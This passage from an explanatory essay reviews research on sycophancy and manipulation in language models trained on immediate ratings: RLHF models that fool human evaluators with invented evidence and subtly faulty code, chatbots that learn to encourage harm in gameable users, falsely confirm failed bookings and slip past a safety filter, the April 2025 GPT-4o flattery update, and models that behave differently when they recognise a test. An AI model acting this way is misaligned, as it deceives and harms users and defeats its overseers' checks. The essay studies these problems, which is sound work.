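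These results are consistent with the theorems, under which sycophancy can fall when the reward favors correction. A high starting point also leaves less room for a rise. With β at 1, a reward gap that takes a model from 30 to 41 percent would take one that starts at 92 percent only to 95. But a high starting point can't explain the four decreases, and most of the habit in these models clearly didn't begin in preference training.

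The findings are less informative about human raters because much of the preference data for these models came from other AI models. Many of the fine-tuning examples were also written by AI models that had already gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy that appears during fine-tuning could therefore come from those models' preference training.

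A second study of OLMo 3 found a much larger effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model abandoned a correct multiple-choice answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12 percent after fine-tuning to 32 percent after preference training. On Yang and colleagues' most similar test, preference training raised the score by only 3.3 points, from about 60 percent. The two tests used different questions and objections, so the size of the effect evidently depends heavily on how it is measured. For Tülu 3, both teams found a slight decrease.

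The increase in OLMo 3 didn't come from a preference for agreement in the data, since the preferred responses were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6 percent of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that had written the responses. In half the data, a large model wrote every preferred response and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model was better at most things, but it was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. Training the student to favor one model's responses over the other's taught it how the two models differed, including in how often they gave in, even though almost none of the examples showed that difference. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the student gave in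 only 0.6 percent of the time.

This case used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward follows from the same formula for the optimal policy, so the covariance theorem still applies. The reward came to favor giving in even though the comparisons, taken one by one, favored correcting the user, so a bias in the reward does not have to come from a bias in people's choices between agreeing and correcting.

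That makes the problem hard to find by inspecting the data. Blank and colleagues used a method that had worked for another unwanted behavior to identify the comparisons most responsible, and removed up to 60,000 of them. The trained model still gave in about as often.

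## Have models trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead their raters?

A model that gives in to a mistaken user hasn't necessarily fooled anyone, because the user already held the belief. To find out whether training on immediate ratings makes models better at misleading people, researchers have to ask people to judge answers from before and after training, then check those judgments against the truth. One team did this with paid evaluators, and another trained models on the ratings of simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Not all of these cases involved a payoff within a single turn.

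### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model answers a two-choice question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argues for its answer. In the second, it writes a Python program to solve a given problem. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests that come with the problem, an average of 34.

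For the first task, the researchers trained models with two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to build a reward model for programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study checked programs in a similar way, with two or three simple tests of their own. The correlation between the test-based reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

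The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
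|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. In the third row, approval rose 14.3 points, and wrong verdicts (accepting a faulty program or rejecting a working one) rose 14.4 points. If the number of working programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work.

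The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't stop trying either. Readers used their full three minutes on both the original and the trained model's answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness rather than a stand-in for human approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

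Before RLHF, the model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot. It might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or cite evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its reasoning errors were subtler. Both versions invented evidence, but evaluators found the RLHF model's inventions more convincing, especially when they included statistics. The RLHF model also supported wrong answers with real but selective quotes from the passage, which could mislead even a reader who checked them.

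The trained model's faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators thought of but only 26.8 percent of the full set. Evaluators easily found the mistake in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3 percent.

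Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behavior. The detector did little better than chance on the new models, although a similar method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The payoff in this experiment fell within one turn, because the model wrote one answer, received one score, and had no later conversation to gain from. The human evaluators took no part in the training, but whatever the models had learned from the automatic rewards also worked on them.

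### Could the model have learned to be right?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a serious weakness in the experiment, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they tried to build on its code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question whether this experiment shows how often standard RLHF produces the behavior.

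During training, the reward model for the question task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could not check which answer was right. The model being trained received only part of the passage, because the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model picked the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

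The model raised its score by writing better arguments, since a model in this position can't raise it by finding the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason step by step before answering. With an honest way to earn a higher reward available, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50.

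They then put the shortened passages back but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They say this ended the reward hacking, because they use the term only when accuracy falls. But Wen and colleagues had originally reported something similar, with reward rising while accuracy stayed flat. This run suggests that missing information wasn't the only cause of the original drop in accuracy, since the drop disappeared while the information was still missing. Nobody showed the new models' arguments to people, so we don't know how convincing they were.

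The original team told the critics that the limits were part of the design, because a person in a hurry can't check a long text either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention the limits and presented the setup as ordinary RLHF. A developer who noticed that a model couldn't see the text it was answering questions about would normally fix the problem.

The programming result has held up better, partly because the critics examined it less. They found that the code truncated roughly 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code without any pressure to fool a reader. The critics did not retrain the programming model to test this.

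The measurements on people still stand, because evaluators did accept more wrong answers from these models, but the criticism narrows the range of cases they apply to. They are good evidence about training where neither the model nor the judge can establish the truth, as with the café plan, since nobody can look up whether the business will survive. They are weak evidence about training where both can.

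### Training on users who want encouragement

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied ratings from a chatbot's users rather than from hired annotators. (Micah Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues and the earlier theory of changing preferences.) The users were simulated, and a second language model rated each response from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the process with the new version.

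They built four settings. In the first, users tell a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence, and want encouragement. In the second, users ask political questions that reveal their own views. In the third, users ask for help with a booking, but the booking tool always fails and the users can't see the error. In the fourth, users wonder whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking.

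The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, it behaved harmfully in all four settings. When a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit considered taking medicine from work to sell, the trained chatbot described this as a kind of loan and praised the plan. Problematic behavior also rose sharply in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

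These results show that if some users reward harmful encouragement, a model can learn this quickly through a fairly simple training method, even after earlier safety training. The researchers set the simulated users' preferences, so the results don't show how real users rate such answers.

Whether the results apply to a per-turn objective depends on how the researchers assigned credit. In two of the settings, conversations lasted one turn, so the only rating was for the response itself. In the other two, conversations could last two turns. When they did, the researchers averaged the ratings and gave both responses the same label, so the first response could earn a thumbs-up because of what happened after it.

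| Setting | Turns | What the chatbot learned to do | Ratings that counted for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Encourage harmful behavior | Its own |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Its own |
| Booking | 2 | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip | Its own and the next |
| Risky action | 2 | Play down the dangers | Its own and the next |

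The influence in the last setting has a delayed payoff. In the simulation, a user who takes the risky action has a good experience and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Removing the second rating from the first response's score would remove this incentive, as supporters of short horizons expect. The researchers describe their setup as unrealistic.

In the booking setting, a false confirmation probably earns a high rating immediately, because the user is pleased and can't see the error. But training there used both ratings, so the experiment can't show how much of this behavior a one-turn objective would have produced. Only the therapy and political settings bear directly on per-turn training, and the chatbot became harmful in both.

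Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is poor evidence that longer horizons add no harm. Still, the harm they measured required very little looking ahead.

### Picking out the 2 percent

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is implausible, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a mixed population. Most users now rewarded sound advice, and in the most extreme version only 2 percent were *gameable*, meaning that harmful behavior could win their approval. In one-turn conversations, the trained chatbot still gave harmful encouragement to the gameable users and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

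Some invented ratings show why a small minority can be enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and caution 7. If q is the probability that a particular user is gameable, encouragement has the higher expected rating when

9q + 2(1 − q) > 4q + 7(1 − q),

which means when q is above one half. A chatbot that treated all users alike would never encourage them if only 2 percent were gameable. But suppose a certain phrase appears in the messages of 90 percent of gameable users and 1 percent of the others. Among users who write that phrase, about 65 percent are gameable, so encouragement is now the better choice for them.

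In a post about the experiments, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training data is about Paris. Similarly, a service with millions of users could supply plenty of examples even if only a tiny share of them are gameable.

The main experiment gave the model an unusually plain cue about which users were gameable. Each user came with a short profile, and the profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. One critic objected that it was misleading to claim the model had learned to identify these users, because the researchers had "directly told" it who was manipulable.

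Carroll, replying as micahcarroll, conceded that this was a poor design choice the team had locked in early. He argued that the choice probably hadn't helped the team's case, because safety training makes a model more careful with a user described as gullible. He also pointed out that these users disliked hard truths and gave a thumbs-up only for encouragement, but weren't easy to persuade in general. The profile didn't mention these preferences.

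The team ran further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, and gameable users liked red. The chatbot learned to target them faster than it had with the gullible profiles. It also learned faster with no profile when the user's message made it fairly clear whether the user was gameable.

When the messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn ones. In another test, gameable users and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

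These tests answer much of the objection, since the word "gullible" evidently wasn't needed. But a favorite color that separates the two groups perfectly is a much clearer signal than anything in real conversations, and Carroll agreed that the question needs more experiments.

They also show a benefit of a short horizon. Training over two turns can reward a first response that draws out useful information about the user, while training on one turn cannot. One-turn training still rewards using what the user has already revealed, and many chat systems now remember details about their users, so the model may have a lot of this information before its first response.

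The critic concluded from the experiments that the user and the rater probably shouldn't be the same person. Williams and colleagues agree that hired annotators are harder to exploit in one respect. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. It can't limit its worst behavior to the people most likely to reward it, though annotators may still be wrong, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often were.

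### What the safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user ratings without the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, which did little to reduce harmful behavior even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

The second was a filter, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations before each round of training and removed those it considered harmful. This often helped, but in the therapy and political settings the chatbot became harmful even though the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. The researchers' explanation is that slightly encouraging answers got through the filter and were rated higher than neutral ones, and the chatbot extrapolated from the difference. In the therapy setting, the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation, because the chatbot kept producing behavior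 for which it had never received a thumbs-up.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead began raising doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who decides not to travel doesn't discover that the booking failed. The filter often let this through, even though the researchers had given it the hidden error messages and told it that concealing errors was deceptive.

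Standard tests were not much better at finding the problem. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse than the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Those benchmarks contain no sign that a user would reward harmful encouragement, so they never triggered the behavior. When all users were gameable, mixing in safety examples improved the scores but left most of the harm in place.

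The researchers also asked the chatbot to reason in private before it answered, which it hadn't done in training. The reasoning rarely contained an openly harmful motive. Much more often, it included an argument that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, according to the profile, and the chatbot still reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Searching the reasoning for a stated plan to exploit people would therefore miss most of the cases.

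### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users supplied some of the ratings in the third case. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

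OpenAI published its first explanation on April 29. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model was too supportive and insincere.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

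OpenAI offered this explanation cautiously, as an early assessment. It has not published a comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. The incident fits the theory that immediate ratings reward flattery, but it can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

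In training, the payoff probably came within a single turn. OpenAI describes reward signals that rate the model's response to a prompt, and a thumbs-up also applies to one particular response. Nothing in this description gives a response credit for keeping a user happy the following week, but the model still became excessively flattering.

The decision to release the model may have added a longer horizon. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings and patterns of use with those for the old model. Choosing between models based on patterns of use is the kind of outer selection that brought hidden incentives back in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI has not disclosed how long this model's trial lasted or how much weight the company gave to patterns of use.

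The trial was also one of the checks that failed. Its users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if they enjoyed being flattered. A test that measures success by users' approval can't detect that a model has become too good at winning it.

OpenAI's other tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding, general chat and safety, with the safety tests concentrating on harm by malicious users. The results looked good, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't yet made that research part of the launch process.

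The best warning came from the staff who talk to each model before release. Some of them thought this model's behavior was slightly off, although their comments were mostly about tone and nobody formally reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted favorable numbers over these impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when user trials look good.

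The update lasted only a few days, partly because so many people were using it and the flattery was obvious. The behavior in the therapy experiment appeared with a small minority of users, so it would have been much harder to notice from outside. It might not have changed an average over everyone in a trial.

### Sycophancy in current models

After the rollback, OpenAI announced that it would refine its training and its models' standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

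Anthropic now reports on sycophancy when it releases a model. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. This suggests that discouraging flattery can push a model too far the other way. Fein and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to remove the bias toward agreement from reward models. On overall alignment, Sonnet 5 still fell short of Anthropic's more capable Opus and Mythos models.

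The improvement is encouraging, but the incentive to flatter may remain. A developer can reduce sycophancy by changing the reward, the example responses or the model's instructions, and only the first changes the reward a flattering answer gets in training. Less sycophancy also doesn't necessarily mean fewer misled raters, since Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators without needing to agree with anything they had said.

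Such tests are also becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognize them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect on behavior is, or even its direction. If models flatter less when they recognize a test, their scores will understate how much they flatter in ordinary use.

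A model could also do well on a sycophancy test without recognizing that it is being tested, because the test lacks the cues that trigger its worst behavior. Williams and colleagues recommend testing a model on the kinds of prompts and users from its training. Outside testers usually can't do this, because only the developer has that data.

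## Does influence aimed at one rating leave a lasting change in the person?

Praise for the café plan may leave the owner confident enough to sign a lease weeks after giving the rating. How well myopia protects people's preferences and beliefs depends on how much of this kind of influence remains after the rating.

### Changes that earn no reward

Carroll and colleagues would classify the owner's lasting confidence differently from the MONA team. Under the MONA team's definition, a per-turn system has no control incentive over the owner's confidence next month.

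Carroll and colleagues instead compare the owner's development with what it would have been without the system. If praise is the highest-scoring answer and leaves the owner overconfident for a month, then by their definition the per-turn objective creates an incentive for influence, even though the overconfidence adds no reward. They describe this definition as broader than those based on causal diagrams. It also covers side effects like the clickbait reader's loss of trust.

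The broad definition includes changes that people welcome, such as learning from an honest answer how to read a set of accounts, but it is closer to what a user cares about, which is whether they will think differently afterward. The control-incentive definition is more useful to a developer who wants to know what training will optimize for. Under a per-turn objective, any change in the user is a side effect of giving the most pleasing answer in that turn. The change will often be smaller than with a longer horizon, but nothing in the objective limits it.

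### When are side effects harmless?

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider things like political beliefs, which are easy to harm on purpose and hard to write a good reward for. They argue that removing the incentive to control such beliefs is enough to protect them only if the beliefs are also *stable*, meaning that actions with some other aim are unlikely to harm them.

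They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box. The box comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places, but it stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, having to type out a full command before deleting a project prevents accidents, but it won't stop an intruder, who can type it too.

The three researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. They also acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to change a belief may still change it systematically as a side effect. One ordinary behavior with bad results can show that something is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove stability. Several earlier safety proposals relied on stability without acknowledging it.

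A chat system trained on immediate ratings is a hard case for this assumption because training rewards it for influencing the rater's beliefs and mood in whatever ways raise the rating, and the rater still has those beliefs a minute later. Farquhar and colleagues mention a related problem from earlier work by Armstrong and Gorman, in which an agent may systematically influence something it has no incentive to control because that thing is statistically linked to its reward. The owner's confidence today is linked in this way to their confidence next month, so an answer that raises the first will tend to raise the second.

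### What one flattering answer does

The most direct evidence on flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 families, so the rates may not apply to models of late 2026.

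According to the paper, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. A chart shows each model's difference from that figure, and the differences average 48 points. The models therefore endorsed the action about 87 percent of the time, more than twice as often as people.

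The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The human rate was zero because of this selection, so a percentage increase over it can't be calculated. On 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, the models endorsed the action 47 percent of the time. The headline figure of 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47.

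Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, then read a single reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirmation than after criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

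| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
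| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The experiments with imagined conflicts closely match the per-turn case, because participants read one reply and then rated it. Training on their quality ratings would favor affirmation, which would also make people less willing to apologize and strengthen their intention to return, even though a per-turn objective does not reward future visits. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation.

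Making the advice sound machine-like or telling participants that an AI had written it did little to protect them. Neither change had a detectable effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. They trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

The researchers took these measurements immediately, so the results can't show whether anyone still felt in the right a week later. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild agreement. So the gap could come from affirmation making people more certain, criticism making them less certain, or both.

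Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare sycophantic replies with neutral ones. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism may account for much of the gap they found. That would be only mildly reassuring, because if training replaces honest criticism with praise, the café owner loses a useful correction even if the praise itself changes nothing.

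### Three weeks of agreement

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often ones where encouragement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions, and none remembered earlier conversations.

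People who used the sycophantic chatbot became somewhat less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The change in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. Their sense that the chatbot understood them kept growing, even though the chatbot started each conversation with no memory of them.

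People spent about as much time with others as before, and their intellectual humility didn't fall. They also didn't rate themselves higher relative to the average person, although PsyPost had reported that effect in experiments with agreeable political chatbots.

The loss of satisfaction with other people was a side effect of the researchers' instruction that the chatbot agree with users. Their analysis suggests that people became less satisfied with their friends because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot. By Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's standard, this is evidence that satisfaction with other people is not entirely stable, although a difference of 0.19 points is a minor harm for any one person.

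In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best. Hall and Hart's participants also enjoyed validation more but learned less from it. Training on such immediate choices would favor the sycophantic behavior that left people slightly less satisfied with their friends.

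### Changing opinions on purpose

Research on political opinion is a useful comparison because its chatbots were told to change people's minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

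Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which chatbots can't force on users.

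This supports the suggestion that political beliefs are fairly stable. If a chatbot instructed to change a view moved it by only 1 point in eight weeks, a system trained just to earn good ratings would presumably move it less. But the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and it argued against what people already believed, whereas a flattering system can agree with its users on every subject, every day.

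The 21 points are harder to apply to per-turn training because they come from a whole conversation, where an early reply can set up a later one. A per-turn objective doesn't reward that preparation. Still, a user who asks directly about a policy may get a long, one-sided answer, and raters may like it.

An answer can also change beliefs when persuasion isn't its purpose. In one condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), the researchers removed the chatbot's instruction to persuade people out of a conspiracy belief but still let it supply relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points on average, with no detectable difference from the persuasive version. The data were about nine times as likely if the two versions worked equally well as if they differed. The change was hardly accidental, since the chatbot still presented the case against the belief, but the result suggests that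 an answer's content can shift beliefs about as much without an instruction to persuade.

Influence can change beliefs even when its content is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the chatbots to lie, and belief shifted substantially in both directions. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it. If those ratings were the reward in per-turn training, they would favor the misleading chatbot, with false beliefs as a side effect. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

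Agreement may do less to strengthen political beliefs than these results suggest. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot could make them more confident. Someone who already holds a firm political view may have less room to become more certain than an undecided café owner or someone wondering whether they owe a friend an apology.

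### How long do the changes last?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up among these experiments. AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argued for positions on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes and six turns. The AI systems moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points of this remained five to ten months later. The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

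About 15 percent of the AI systems' effect therefore remained. If it faded at a steady rate, it halved every two to four months. It could also have dropped sharply in the first few days and then leveled off. The difference matters for the café owner, who may sign the lease within weeks. In the conversations that weakened people's confidence in their political views, the effect lasted up to 21 days.

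Corrections can also speed recovery. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Outside an experiment, a user who now takes more problems to an agreeable chatbot and fewer to friends may be less likely to hear a correction.

Fading also offers less protection when the influence continues. Suppose an effect halves every 13 weeks, so that 94.8 percent of it survives each week, and each week of use adds a new push of size d. The total then approaches

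d / (1 − 0.948),

or about 19 times the weekly push. Applied to the covert political chatbot, this would mean that a shift of 1 point after eight weeks came from weekly pushes of about 0.15 points, and that the total would eventually level off at about 3 points. That is still far less than the effect of one open conversation.

This calculation uses a rate of fading from a different experiment and assumes that the weekly pushes add up, which they may not. In the three-week study, the change in where people sought advice came early and did not clearly grow from week to week. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether such effects would grow or level off over months or years.

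### The effect on later ratings

The theory of changing preferences is about how people evaluate things, but these experiments mostly measured opinions, intentions and feelings about other people. None of them tested whether flattery changes how someone rates later answers. After a month of praise, the café owner might rate honest criticism a 5 instead of a 6, or might be tired of praise and rate the criticism a 7.

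If flattery does lower people's ratings of honest answers, repeated per-turn training could increase flattery over time. A model trained on this month's ratings would flatter users, their ratings next month would favor flattery a little more, and the developer would train the next model on those ratings. Each round of training would still optimize only for ratings of single turns. Cheng and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop between user preferences and model training.

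The researchers also instructed their chatbots to flatter or persuade, whereas training on immediate ratings may produce subtler behavior. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after such training. People would use one version for several months and rate a fixed set of honest and flattering answers at the start, at the end and some months later. Adding a version trained on a longer horizon would show how much lasting change myopia prevents.

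Such a test would need many participants if the effects are small. By a common rule of thumb, it would need around 400 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the three-week study. To detect a shift as small as the one from eight weeks of covert argument, it would need nearly 14,000 per group. Measuring everyone's attitudes beforehand would reduce both numbers.

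## Would a rating given after the consequences are known remove the incentive?

The café owner gives warm praise an 8 right after reading it. If the developer asked again two years later, after the café had closed, the owner might give the same answer a 2. Training on the later ratings would reward a system much less for telling people what they want to hear.

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), published in 2025, Liang and colleagues at Princeton University recommend that raters see the outcome of a response, or a simulation of it, before they rate it. The MONA team took the opposite position that year. They recommend keeping outcomes out of the feedback, because multi-step reward hacking returned in one of their tests when the feedback included outcomes.

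### A forecast that the response can distort

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict where it will lead, and the advice influences that prediction. Liang and colleagues call the resulting estimate the *foresight value*. Write U(s) for how well things go for the person if the true situation is s. The foresight value is the average of U(s) when s follows

b(s | z),

which stands for the person's beliefs given z, their state of mind after reading. The *hindsight value* is the average of U(s) when s instead follows

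P(s),

the prediction of a *world model*, a system that simulates what happens next. The developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, and then a persuasive response can't change its view of the facts.

Suppose the café is worth 10 to the owner if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, and its real chance of success is 30 percent. Praise convinces the owner that the chance is 80 percent, so they open it. The foresight value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A world model with the real odds gives a hindsight value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. Honest criticism persuades the owner to drop the plan, which is worth 0 on both measures. Praise therefore scores 6 points higher than criticism under immediate ratings but 4 points lower under hindsight ratings.

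The response still affects the hindsight value by influencing whether the owner opens the café. That effect should count, since advice is useful when it leads to good decisions. But a response is no longer rewarded for making the future look better than it will be.

### Shopping with a chatbot that knows more

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated online store. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three options or nothing. The chatbot gets a description of each option's price and eight features, with some of them left unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot.

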